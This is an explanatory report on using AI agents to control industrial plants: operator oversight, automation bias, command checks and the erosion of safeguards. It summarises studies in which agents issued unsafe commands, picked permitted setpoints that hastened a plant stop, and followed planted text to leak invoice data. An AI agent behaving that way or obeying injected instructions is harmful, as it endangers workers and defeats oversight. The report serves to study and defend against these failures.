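Some safeguards, like the tunnel's ventilation fan, protect people only while they run. HSE's examples include emergency cooling and injecting a chemical that slows a reaction. These measures need electricity, water or compressed air, and HSE counts such supplies as part of the protective system. An owner who lets an agent control the site's cooling water to save energy may therefore have given it control of part of the safety system, even if the agent's equipment is far from any reactor.

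The safety specification for a safety instrumented system (SIS) includes a maximum rate of spurious trips, which are unnecessary shutdowns caused by a fault in the SIS itself. When an agent drives the pressure to 9 bar, the shutdown is necessary, so it doesn't count towards that maximum, however often it happens.

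## The operator as a limit

In the boiler calculation, an operator who responds to the alarm cuts the accident rate by a factor of ten. That credit assumes somebody who notices the alarm, understands it and has time to act. When an agent joins the plant, people tend to call the same operator the "human in the loop", a phrase that can mean three different jobs:

- The agent proposes each change, and nothing happens until a person approves it.
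- The agent acts by itself while a person supervises and steps in if something looks wrong.
- The agent or the control system is out of action, and people take over and run the process by hand.

An operator who refuses a bad command keeps it from reaching the equipment, while a supervisor can only shorten the time *T* for which a deviation grows. The operator's ability to take over determines how long the plant can run without the agent, and therefore whether switching the agent off is practical.

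| Job | Time | True information | Skill | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Enough to check a change before it is due | Measurements that don't pass through the agent | Knowing what the change will do | A "no" that takes no more effort than a "yes" |
| Supervising | The gap between the first visible sign and the damage | A record of the agent's changes, and working alarms | Recognising a fault early | A stop that doesn't depend on the agent, and permission to use it |
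| Taking over | Minutes to begin, then hours or days | Gauges that work without the control system | Recent practice | Authority to slow down or shut down |

In interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), nearly everyone described human approval as today's default, and many expected a move towards supervision. One interviewee, speaking about the energy industry, wanted people in the loop at the start and expected to "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew. Supervision depends much more than approval on how fast the process moves.

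### Ten minutes, or five

Suppose the food factory pumps cooking oil into a tank that overflows when the level reaches 10 metres. An alarm sounds at 8 metres, and an automatic trip stops the pump at 9 metres. The level normally rises by 0.1 metres a minute.

time before the trip = (trip level − alarm level) / rate of rise

The operator has (9 − 8) / 0.1 = 10 minutes before the trip. If the trip fails, the operator has another 10 minutes before the oil overflows. If the agent doubles the flow, the level rises by 0.2 metres a minute and each period shrinks to 5 minutes.

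As a rule of thumb, safety practice commonly credits an operator only if at least ten minutes are available, and then only for a simple, well-documented response to a clear alarm. Many companies ask for 20 minutes or more, especially if the operator has to work out the cause first. The normal filling rate leaves just enough time to meet the ten-minute rule, but the doubled rate does not. By changing one flow, the agent has removed a protection layer from the calculation, even though the alarm still works and the operator is no less competent. The trip still stops the pump at 9 metres, but the factory now depends on it ten times as much.

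If the pump doesn't respond to commands from the screen and a worker needs two minutes to reach a hand valve and close it, the operator has eight of the ten minutes to notice the alarm, understand it and decide what to do. At the doubled rate, the total falls to five minutes and the operator has three.

The factory could restore the ten minutes by moving the alarm down to 7 metres, or by writing a limit on the flow into the control program. It could also show the operator every change the agent makes. Suppose the agent doubles the flow when the oil is at 6 metres. The alarm sounds ten minutes later, leaving five minutes to act. An operator who saw the change as it happened would have had 15 minutes, if the new flow looked wrong to them.

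### Alarm floods

The oil tank has one alarm, and its operator has nothing else to do. In a larger plant, one fault can spread through connected equipment and set off hundreds of alarms. Engineers call this an alarm flood, and commonly define it as starting when one operator receives more than ten new alarms in ten minutes.

On 24 July 1994, a lightning storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. About five hours later, about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people. The official investigation found that the two operators had received 275 alarms in the last eleven minutes before the explosion, one every 2.4 seconds. That is about 125 per operator in ten minutes, more than twelve times the benchmark.

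HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists several causes besides the alarms. A control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. The screens gave no overview of the process. The company had modified the plant without assessing the consequences, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

The operators had five hours, thirty times the ten-minute minimum, but they lacked accurate information about the valve, and by the end they couldn't have read the alarms, let alone acted on them. An owner who counted only the minutes between an alarm and an accident would have rated these operators a good safeguard.

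Alarm management aims to prevent such floods. Engineers review each of a plant's alarms, remove those that call for no action and rank the rest so that the screen shows the urgent ones first. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested how much this helps in *Managing the unexpected*, using a simulated formaldehyde plant. They divided 92 volunteers, mostly chemical engineering students, into four groups. The first had an ordinary alarm list and the second a prioritised one. The third had the prioritised list and procedures on screen instead of on paper. The fourth had the same tools as the third, plus an AI system (not a language model) that detected faults early, explained their likely consequences and listed the steps to recover.

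Each volunteer dealt with three upsets. In the hardest, the reactor lost cooling and there was a flood of alarms. The group with prioritised alarms let the reactor get dangerously hot less often than the group without them. In the two easier upsets, the AI system helped a lot. Its users reacted and recovered faster than the group with on-screen procedures, and set off fewer alarms. In the hardest upset, the only significant difference between these two groups was that the AI users acknowledged more alarms. With about 21 people in each group, though, the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

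A language model could condense a flood of alarms into a few sentences and give operators the overview that the screens at Milford Haven lacked. It could also leave out the most important alarm. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that false alarms from AI distract operators and add to their mental load, which may lead to further mistakes. It's too early to say whether the benefit would outweigh the harm in a real control room. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for testing language models' advice to industrial plants, lists alarm fatigue and over-reliance among the effects that still require studies with operators.

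### Approving advice that is sometimes wrong

People tend to accept automated advice even when other information contradicts it, which researchers call automation bias. An operator may follow a wrong recommendation, or miss a problem because the software did not flag it. Requiring the operator to approve each action guards mainly against the first mistake, since an agent that overlooks a leak proposes no action for the operator to review.

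The clearest numbers come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

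Ten good suggestions were enough to produce this effect, and a plant agent may make thousands of good ones before its first serious mistake. The experiment probably overstates the danger in one respect, because the radiologists knew they were in a study and no patient depended on their answers.

Language models seem to have a similar effect. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians who used an advanced language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses, even when the model was wrong. A model's fluency may make this bias worse. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that language models' smooth explanations make their advice seem more credible.

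A good explanation may not be enough for the operator to catch an AI's error. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports a test in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses judged how likely patients were to need emergency care. They sometimes saw an AI prediction, sometimes notes on the relevant data, and sometimes both. Accurate predictions improved their performance by 50 to 60 per cent. When the prediction was badly wrong, their performance collapsed, even if the notes beside it didn't support the prediction. Participants gave the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, more weight than anything else on the screen.

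Explanations can reduce over-reliance on an AI when checking its answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). For the oil tank, the operator can easily check "the flow has doubled and the level will reach 9 metres in five minutes" against a gauge. A page of reasoning about why a distillation column needs a new pressure would take half an hour to check, so the operator may approve it without doing so. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of decision support in industrial tasks, cites earlier research that links stronger over-reliance to harder tasks and more elaborate explanations.

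The effort of refusing also affects how often operators refuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra work. An approval screen in a plant would create the same problem if approving took one button press and refusing meant filling in a form.

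Trained operators may do better than these volunteers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine of the studies it collected and none in four others. In five of the nine, paid online workers did tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent where experts did tasks that resembled their own jobs. The radiologists are an exception, since they were experts at a familiar task. Experienced plant operators probably catch a good share of wrong recommendations, but nobody has measured that share well enough to use it in a safety calculation. The tenfold credit for answering an alarm doesn't apply to approving an agent's proposals.

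Workload makes the estimate harder still. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that people skip their own checks most when their mental workload is high. The evidence on time pressure alone is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, cites one experiment in which time pressure increased people's dependence on automation and another in which it reduced it.

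One remedy is to have operators write down their own decision before they see the agent's. *Trusting the Tool* notes that this reduces over-reliance, and *Automation Bias*, a reference page on control rooms, recommends it for language models. *Automation Bias* also suggests displaying a model's advice separately from instrument readings and training operators on examples of the model's mistakes.

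Deciding first takes time, however. If an agent proposes 50 changes in an eight-hour shift and each independent decision takes three minutes, the operator spends two and a half hours on them and the agent saves little work. An owner could reserve the procedure for changes that are hard to reverse and rely on the control program's limits for the rest.

Operators can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. People stop using an aid that raises too many false alarms, and *Automation Bias* describes a similar loss of attention when a model's output is usually generic. An operator who has read many bland paragraphs about "monitoring the situation closely" may skip one that mentions a leak.

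### What no rule foresaw

Most of the evidence so far that the operator is a weak safeguard comes from tests that researchers built around a known right answer. Plants also have problems that nobody listed in advance. Amazu and colleagues note that companies don't usually automate the recovery from safety alarms, because the possible causes vary too widely. In the hardest upset in their study, the cooling water system had a fault that no setpoint change could fix and only a worker in the field could repair. The control room operator had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes, until that worker had presumably finished.

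Operators also have information that never reaches a computer. They may hear a pump running rough, smell hot insulation, or remember that a particular valve sticks in frosty weather. A worker on the food factory's early shift would have felt the cool water that the formal proofs missed.

People can also ask what a command is for. On the Stuttgart production line, the right response to the failed conveyor was to call a supervisor, because a person could look for the cause before anything moved. In the Ohio State study, wrong predictions misled the nurses, but neither the nurses nor the AI did better in every case.

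It is hard to say how often operators prevent accidents. The usual example, from a water works in Oldsmar, Florida, is disputed. Amazu and colleagues observe that plants log operators' manual interventions but rarely analyse them. Failures like Milford Haven are officially investigated, but a successful correction is recorded only as a setpoint change in the plant's data historian, so the published record probably makes operators look worse than they are. Owners who want to know how much an agent's supervisors contribute could start by analysing those logs.

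Operators are most useful for unfamiliar problems in slow processes, while automatic limits work better for fast, predictable faults.

### Running the plant by hand

An operator who stops the agent still has to run the plant. If the agent only adjusts setpoints, this may be easy, because the PLCs keep the control loops running. If an intruder has changed the control programs, or the owner no longer trusts the readings on the screen, people may have to open valves and read gauges themselves.

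Running equipment by hand takes practice, which automation removes. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that operators who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment safely without it. *The digital scalpel*, a paper on surgery, makes the same point about autopilots, which made flying much safer but let pilots' manual skills and awareness decline. An operator who last controlled a boiler by hand three years ago may know the procedure but carry it out too slowly.

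Handing over control can also be confusing. In *Turn-Taking and Coordination in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems for Real-Time Applications*, Hildebrandt considers control rooms where several language-model agents and several operators share communication channels during an upset, and argues that free conversation doesn't reliably settle whose turn it is or who has authority. An operator might take over a valve while an agent is still carrying out an earlier request to move it.

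Staffing is a stricter limit. Suppose each loop in manual mode needs one minute of attention in every ten. One operator can then look after at most ten loops, so a plant with 60 loops needs six operators at once. Covering 48 hours in 12-hour shifts would take 24 operator shifts, whereas the automated plant might have needed four.

Few organisations seem able to operate manually for long. In a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, only 15 per cent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. Some of the others could presumably keep part of their output going. Respondents were also estimating their own organisations' abilities, and their estimates might be too high or too low. An industry coalition cited the survey figure, which The IT Nerd (2026) reported in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks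 threaten critical infrastructure*.

If a cyber incident forces a plant into manual operation, operators could easily have to keep it up for more than 48 hours. In a survey of industrial security, SANS (2025) found that 22 per cent of organisations had had a cyber incident in the past year and that 40 per cent of the incidents disrupted operations. Victims contained 60 per cent of incidents within 48 hours, but nearly a fifth took more than a month to put right. Many of these incidents would not have required manual operation.

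More organisations have a plan for reduced or manual operation than have the staff to sustain it. In a 2023 SANS survey, 56 per cent of organisations had a documented and exercised plan for running their engineering systems this way during a cyber incident. An afternoon exercise tests whether staff know the steps, but not whether there are enough staff to keep going for several days.

The food factory can stop, throw away a batch and restart when the controls work again, but a town's water works can't. If its staff can't run the pumps by hand, switching off a misbehaving agent may interrupt the water supply, so the operator with the authority to do it will hesitate, much as the staff at Milford Haven kept their unit running.

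## Software checks between the model and the controller

Since an operator can't give full attention to every command an agent sends, engineers also use command checks. A command check is software between the model and the controller that allows or refuses each proposed action. When the food factory's agent tries to write 65 °C to the tank's setpoint, the check receives the call first and either passes the value to the PLC or refuses the call. After a refusal, the agent usually gets a reason and can try something else.

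The main kinds of check differ in the information they use:

| Kind of check | What it uses | What it might do with "65 °C" |
|---|---|---|
| Text filter | The wording of the request | Allow it, since the wording looks harmless |
| Second model as judge | The request and a written description of the situation | Give an opinion, which may vary between runs |
| Fixed rules | The request and the current measurements | Refuse it if too little water covers the steam coil |
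| Simulation | The request, the measurements and a mathematical model of the tank | Predict the next half hour and refuse if the water gets too hot |

Fixed rules are the easiest of these checks to picture. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) studies them on airline bookings. Before an agent cancels a reservation, a short program looks it up and checks that the airline's policy allows the cancellation. The program doesn't call another model or change anything itself.

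Developers can also write the safety rules into the model's instructions and rely on the model to follow them. *APEXA* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with enforcing the rules in program code at Argonne National Laboratory, where agents help to run X-ray experiments. It tested four models on 50 scenarios each, all designed to provoke an unsafe command to a simulated motor controller. When the rules were only in the instructions, 15 of the 200 trials produced an unsafe command, compared with none when code checked the same rules before every command. The zero is unsurprising because the code blocks exactly what the rules name, but the 15 failures are a good reason not to rely on instructions alone.

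### One command, two right answers

Taukoor and colleagues at Singapore Management University explained in November 2026 why no check can judge some commands correctly from the text alone. In their example, a worker asks a chat interface to run a machine slowly. The command is fine if nothing interrupts the machine's light curtain and its other safety conditions hold, but it could injure someone whose arm is in the beam.

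A check that always returns the same answer for the same text will return the same answer for both states of the light curtain, so it will be wrong in one of them. Randomizing the answer doesn't help. If the check allows the command with probability *q*, it is right with probability *q* when the curtain is clear and 1 − *q* when an arm is in the way. The expected number of right answers over the two cases is *q* + (1 − *q*) = 1, whatever *q* is.

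No model, however capable, can tell from a command's text alone whether the command is safe if that depends on the machine's state, because the state is missing from its input. A check that has the permitted range can still refuse a speed above the machine's maximum from the text, because that speed is wrong in every state. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes a gate that authorises a command, rejects it, or defers the decision when a critical fact is unknown.

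To see how real models behave, Taukoor and colleagues wrote 15 pairs of cases for a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. Each pair combined one command with two machine states, one in which the rules allowed it and one in which they forbade it. In 12 pairs the states differed in a single value. Four models with downloadable weights judged each case five times, and the most frequent answer counted. A model scored a pair only if it got both cases right:

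| Pairs correct, out of 15 | Text only | Text and rules | Text, rules and machine state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Ordinary program applying the rules | – | – | 15 |

Without the machine state, models got three pairs right by luck, since both cases in a pair had identical inputs and the models' answers varied from run to run. With the state, three of the four models improved, while Llama still refused nearly everything. The researchers then swapped the two states within each pair, and the two best models correctly reversed their answers in 14 and 11 pairs, so they were evidently using the values.

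Counting pairs avoids a problem with ordinary accuracy, which depends on how many of the test cases are unsafe. The full test had 50 cases, 33 of them unsafe. Given only the text, Mistral Small refused all 50 and scored 66 per cent, while Mistral 7B allowed all 50 and scored 34 per cent, though neither could tell safe cases from unsafe ones. If most of the cases had been safe, Mistral 7B would have scored higher than Mistral Small.

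The ordinary program got a perfect score because the researchers had used the same rules to set the right answers, so the score shows only that the rules and the state together contain enough information to decide. Taukoor and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They wrote the commands, chose the machine states and made up the rules for two of the three systems. The state values were complete, current and clearly labelled, which a plant can't guarantee, and no command ran on real or simulated equipment. Fifteen pairs are too few to show how reliable a model is in general. A current frontier model would probably score close to 15 with the state, but it would still have to guess without it.

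The researchers also gave a larger set of commands to two text filters, which are models trained to flag harmful content. Llama Guard 3 flagged none of the 28 commands that tested interlocks. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12 of them, but it also flagged 26 of 49 harmless commands. It missed only two of the 87 commands that openly asked to get around a protection. Text filters can therefore help when a user states a harmful purpose, but they are little use against an ordinary request that is unsafe because of its timing.

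### What makes a recommendation admissible

*ADMITBench*, which the company Refiant and Imperial College London released in August 2026, tests more than whether a command breaks a rule. The model has to submit its recommendation as a structured record. This contains the proposed action, the suspected fault, the measurements the model relied on, the checks already done, the model's authority and confidence, and a way to undo the action. The record then goes through five gates:

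1. **Integrity.** The record is complete, and its references match the description of the plant.
2. **Evidence.** The measurements it cites are available, current and consistent with the plant's state.
3. **Hazard.** It deals with the danger that matters, or hands the decision to somebody who can.
4. **Permission.** The model's authority and the plant's procedures allow the action, and the record includes any recovery plan the action requires.
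5. **Consequence.** A simulation or a rule predicts that the plant will stay within its safe limits for a set period.

A recommendation that fails any check is inadmissible and gets no score, so even an excellent explanation can't make up for a missing permission. The model has one of three levels of authority: it may only give advice, act with a person's approval, or act alone within fixed bounds. It can't raise its own level by arguing that the situation requires it.

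The framework's most useful idea is to judge the action separately from the diagnosis, because a model can correctly identify a loss of cooling and still recommend something the procedures forbid, or have no idea what is wrong and rightly call a supervisor. Under the framework, holding, verifying and escalating count as proper answers.

The same record always gets the same verdict from the same version of the framework, because none of the five gates uses a language model as a judge. But people write the rules for each plant, and a mistake in them produces the same wrong verdict every time.

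There are no findings yet on how often models give admissible advice. The first release covers a cooled reactor and a distillation column, both described by the same team, and reports no model scores. The first results using its gates came three months later.

### Five set-ups on one simulated plant

In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) applied the gates, which they had helped design, to a simulated chemical plant. The plant has eight control loops, 22 alarms and a separate simulated SIS with 11 safety functions. An agent could change setpoints within fixed ranges, alter the production rate, start standby pumps and request a few auxiliary operations. It couldn't change the safety functions' limits or override the functions.

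The researchers ran 20 scenarios with one to three faults each. Without an agent, 18 of them ended in a plant stop, which means that the safety system shut the plant down or the simulation broke off. With agents, the number of stops depended on the model and the check:

| Check | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Time per decision (GPT-5 nano) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranges only | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 | 8 seconds |
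| Second model as judge | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 | 20 seconds |
| Simulation | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 | 118 seconds |
| First four gates | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 28 seconds |
| All five gates | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 99 seconds |

The choice of check made little difference for the three stronger models, but the first four gates nearly halved the number of stops for Llama, the smallest model. Some of that improvement may come from filling in the record, which could push a weak model towards a definite action. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops means very little.

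In a separate test, an agent submitted proposals that were meant to be inadmissible, and the gates blocked them in only 12 of 20 cases.

Checks mattered more in another version of the experiment, in which GPT-5 nano could make a new decision every five minutes while a fault lasted. It stopped the plant nine times with fixed ranges only, 11 times with a judge, and five times with either the simulation or the first four gates. In one scenario a drum was leaking, and the agent without a further check chose a setpoint that was within its permitted range but drained the drum faster. The plant stopped at minute 23, whereas with no agent it would have lasted until about minute 46. With the simulation, the agent chose an action that kept enough liquid in the drum until the leak ended.

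The judge probably performed poorly because it was a second call to the same model, and the two calls can share a misunderstanding. *Engineering process plants as code in the age of agentic AI* (2026) similarly argues that in plant design, a reviewer built on the same model as the designer isn't truly independent. A judge from another developer might do better, but the experiment didn't include one.

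In principle, simulation is the most useful check, because it can reveal a consequence that nobody wrote a rule about. Here, though, it had an unfair advantage because it ran on an exact copy of the plant and started from the plant's true state. A real digital twin has errors in both. The researchers also paused the plant during each decision, whereas on a real plant the fault would have kept developing during those 118 seconds. In *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants*, Gill, Vyas and colleagues (2025) had already addressed this problem by requiring a person or the safety system to take over if the agent finds no valid action within a time limit.

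### Are rules and machine state enough?

The light-curtain proof shows that a check needs the machine's state, but a check with both rules and state can still be wrong. Let σ(*c*, *s*) be the right answer for command *c* in state *s*. A real check computes *R*(*c*, *ŝ*), where *R* is the set of rules somebody wrote and *ŝ* is the state the sensors report. The rules can be incomplete, the reported state can be false or old, and the danger may depend on earlier commands as well as the present one.

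Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured the effect of incomplete rules on agents that manage IT systems. One of their checks tested each command against declared safety conditions at write time, and it let through no unsafe change in 3,520 trials. When they tested it on five hazards that the conditions didn't cover, it let all five through. The food factory's list of properties was also incomplete, so at 06:00 a program that met all of them supplied cool water.

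An owner could set the checks to refuse every command that no rule explicitly permits. A gap in the rules then leads to an unnecessary refusal, which is often a less serious mistake than allowing a harmful command. But refusing can also cause problems. In the simulated chemical plant, doing nothing led to a stop in 18 of 20 scenarios.

A model could also work out the detailed rules for each situation. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) gave a model a few general rules, such as not harming anyone, and a map of the robot's surroundings. The model turned the general rules into precise constraints, which ordinary code enforced. It never received the user's messages, so a user couldn't persuade it to change the rules. When attackers tried to trick the robot into harmful behaviour, the share of unsafe plans that went ahead fell from 92 per cent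 to under 3 per cent, or to about 5 per cent if the attacker could see the guardrail's internal workings. The remaining failures occurred when the model missed a constraint or wrote a wrong one.

False measurements are harder to handle, because the check may rely on the same faulty sensor as the controller. If the tank has a second thermometer, the check can defer when the two disagree.

The check should also get its information directly from the plant, not from the agent. Zheng and colleagues tried a check that used version numbers to detect whether data had changed since the agent read it. When the agent supplied the version number, 4.9 per cent of decisions led to an unsafe change, compared with none when the surrounding software had recorded it.

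A measurement can also be correct when the check reads it and out of date a moment later. For example, somebody may reach through the light curtain after the check has approved the command but before the motor starts. In the IT trials, the researchers forced a conflicting change into that gap, and 45.5 per cent of writes were then unsafe, the same share as with no check. Combining the check and the write into one step reduced this to zero. Two stricter checks were just as safe but blocked many commands that were still safe after a harmless change. The one that refused whenever the relevant record had changed blocked 80 per cent of them, and the one that refused whenever anything had changed blocked them all. In a plant, where some measurement is always changing, the strictest check would refuse nearly every command.

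A PLC can check a condition and act on it in almost a single step, because only milliseconds pass between reading its inputs and setting its outputs. Software on another computer can't match that. Any rule that depends on quickly changing conditions therefore has to be in the PLC or the wiring, even if other software also checks the model's commands.

The last objection concerns sequences of actions that each look safe in isolation but together produce an unsafe outcome, which *SafetyDrift* (2026) calls safety drift. The boiler that wears out from repeated pressure changes is an example, because each setpoint passes the rules and the current pressure doesn't show how often the agent has changed it. A check that keeps a record of past changes could count them and refuse any more after a set number. Anything in the past can become part of the state that the check examines, provided that somebody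 realises it matters, so to that extent the objection is another case of incomplete rules.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, built a check for office agents that records which data each file came from. In their main example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Planted text leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a report and then ask to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so the request looks fine by itself. The check detected 89 per cent of 120 violations, and when it could block actions, it cut one agent's unsafe effects from 43 to 5 per cent.

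People who approve requests also need to see the history behind them. In a test with 80 volunteers, those shown an ordinary approval prompt accepted 55 per cent of unsafe requests, while those shown the user's original restriction and a summary of the earlier steps' combined effect accepted 24 per cent. A plant would need to track different things from an office, such as heating cycles or hours at high pressure, and nobody has shown that these results apply there.

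### Why the plant still needs its safety system

A command check acts only when a command arrives. If the boiler's pressure control fails when no command is being sent, the check has nothing to refuse, and only the other safeguards can act. A command can also be safe when the check approves it and become dangerous an hour later because something else has changed. The check no longer applies by then, but the interlocks and the SIS still do.

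A check often runs on an ordinary server and uses the control system's own sensors, so it lacks the separation that lets safety layers fail independently. In the simulated chemical plant, the safety functions used the true process values, so a faulty pressure sensor that gave the controllers wrong readings couldn't affect the safety functions. *ADMITBench* warns that its results don't replace a functional-safety assessment or the verification of an SIS's integrity level. Taukoor and colleagues likewise want the controller's independent interlocks to stay in place.

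The tests so far are also much too small to support a safety claim. Even if a model had judged all 15 of the Singapore pairs correctly, and the pairs were a fair sample of real commands, its true failure rate could still be as high as 18 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. SIL 1, the lowest integrity level, allows at most 10 per cent.

A good check can make dangerous situations rarer. If a check stopped nine out of ten of the agent's bad commands in the boiler calculation, the accident rate would fall from one per 10,000 years to one per 100,000. This tenfold reduction is the most an engineer could claim for ordinary control software, and only if whatever caused the bad command didn't also disable the check.

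## How the limits weaken

The boiler calculation used a constant probability of failure for each safeguard throughout the year. In a working plant, a safeguard may be fully functional in March and disconnected in April without any change on the operators' screens. Erosion is the gap between a safeguard as designed and its actual condition on a given day. An agent's leverage depends on that actual condition, so it can grow even if the agent doesn't change.

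The boiler's SIS shows how large the gap can get. Its PFD of 0.01 is an average over the year between two tests. On any one day, the figure depends on the rate of hidden failures (λ = 0.02 a year) and the time *t* since the last successful test:

PFD on the day ≈ λ*t*

A bypass raises the figure to 1 at once. Suppose, as before, that an agent causes one dangerous demand a year and that the relief valve fails one time in 100. If the SIS stayed in the same condition, the boiler would have accidents this often:

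| Condition of the SIS | PFD on the day | Average time between accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Six months since the last test | 0.01 | 10,000 years |
| Five years since the last test | 0.1 | 1,000 years |
| Bypassed | 1 | 100 years |

The agent sends the same commands in all three cases.

### Forms of erosion

People usually bypass a trip for a good reason. A technician replacing one of the boiler's pressure sensors disables the trip for an hour so that the work doesn't shut down the burner. If the spare part is late and the shift ends, the trip may stay disabled. The boiler runs normally without it, so nobody has to restore the trip to keep production going.

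Postponing tests weakens a limit gradually. Delaying the yearly test by a month adds less than 0.002 to the PFD, so each delay is easy to justify, especially if the test requires stopping the boiler. But 48 consecutive one-month delays leave five years between tests.

Safety and control systems that start out separate may later share a network or a workstation. Schneider Electric, which makes safety controllers, describes a growing demand to integrate the two so that owners can update both in the same way, and it warns that every added connection increases the risk. The warning comes from sales material for security products, but owners do face a trade-off, because a completely isolated controller is harder to update.

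Remote access can remove the need to be in the building to change a controller's program, a barrier that isn't listed in any safety calculation. Suppose the boiler controller's supplier is four hours away by car and asks for a remote connection. The connection saves a day when the first fault occurs, so the factory keeps it.

An alarm can lose its value even when its electronics work. If a boiler's low-water alarm has sounded falsely ten times this month, the operator may silence it the eleventh time without checking the boiler. The tenfold credit for answering the alarm then no longer applies.

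A safeguard can become inadequate even if nobody changes it. The boiler's relief valve is large enough for the present burner. If the factory installs a burner twice as powerful and nobody repeats the hazard study, the valve may be too small from the first day. Management of change is meant to catch such cases.

### Buncefield, 2005

Early on 11 December 2005, petrol overflowed from a storage tank at the Buncefield depot in Hertfordshire, England, and the vapour exploded. The blast injured more than 40 people, and the fire burned for five days. Nobody died, but the toll might have been much worse on a working day. *Buncefield*, a 2011 report by the COMAH Competent Authority (the two British regulators that investigated), traces the overflow to two failed devices and to how the companies involved had looked after them.

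A gauge measured the level in the tank, displayed it in the control room and triggered three alarms at successively higher levels. An independent high-level switch, set above all three, should have closed the valves on the incoming pipelines. At 03:05 the gauge stuck. The level on the screen stopped rising while the tank kept filling, and none of the alarms sounded because all three depended on that gauge. In a layer-of-protection analysis, the three alarms would count as one layer at most. The switch didn't respond either. The supervisors had two and a half hours to act, but no alarm alerted them before petrol began to spill from vents in the roof at 05:37.

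The switch had a lever that let technicians test it without filling the tank, and a padlock was supposed to hold the lever in its working position afterwards. The manufacturer had not explained this to the installers, who seem to have thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering and left it off. Without the padlock, the lever could stay or fall in a position that disabled the switch, even after a successful test.

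This kind of fault undermines the usual remedy of testing more often. If a test leaves the switch disabled with probability *q*, and the switch stays that way until the next test, then roughly:

PFD ≈ *q* + λτ/2

More frequent tests shorten the interval τ but don't affect *q*, the probability that a test leaves the switch disabled. If one test in five disabled the switch, its probability of failure on demand (PFD) could not fall below 0.2 even with daily tests. The manufacturer later removed the cause by adding a pin that stops the lever from moving into the disabling position.

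People at the depot had reasons to doubt both devices. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors freed it themselves or called the maintenance contractor, but nobody found out why it kept sticking. These failures were missing from the defect log, and the operations manager didn't know how frequent they were. According to the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), staff had given up logging the regular faults and had no confidence in the switch, although it had passed maintenance tests.

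People at the site knew about other weaknesses. In April 2004 the tank's previous switch was not working, but they kept using the tank until a new switch arrived in July. Another busy petrol tank ran for at least nine months without a working switch. The control room's screen also had a red emergency stop button that nobody had ever connected to the valves, and several supervisors didn't know this.

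Meanwhile, the amount of fuel passing through the depot had grown fourfold since the late 1960s, and nobody had assessed the risks of the control room's work. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in the pipeline supplying the tank rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without the supervisors' knowledge. At the higher rate, the same space fills in 39 per cent less time. The site's own safety rules required a change review for replacing critical equipment, but nobody carried one out for the new switch.

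Auditors had checked whether management systems existed, but not whether anyone used them. HSE's *Buncefield response* records that five companies were convicted and had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs. The judge blamed slackness, inefficiency and complacency more than cost cutting, which seems fair because the missing padlock saved no money.

### Institute, West Virginia, 2008

On 28 August 2008, a pressure vessel exploded at a Bayer CropScience pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, and killed two workers. Officials advised more than 40,000 people nearby to stay indoors for over three hours. The US Chemical Safety Board found that staff had departed from the written start-up procedure and bypassed safety devices. Its report, *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011), describes how it became possible to bypass the devices and how some operators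 came to see doing so as normal.

The vessel broke down leftover pesticide in a waste stream. Interlocks kept its feed valve closed until conditions inside were right. During a long outage, engineers had replaced the vessel and installed a new control system. When the plant restarted, operators bypassed one interlock, and programmers had left another bypassed. Waste entered before the vessel was ready, and a runaway reaction burst it that night.

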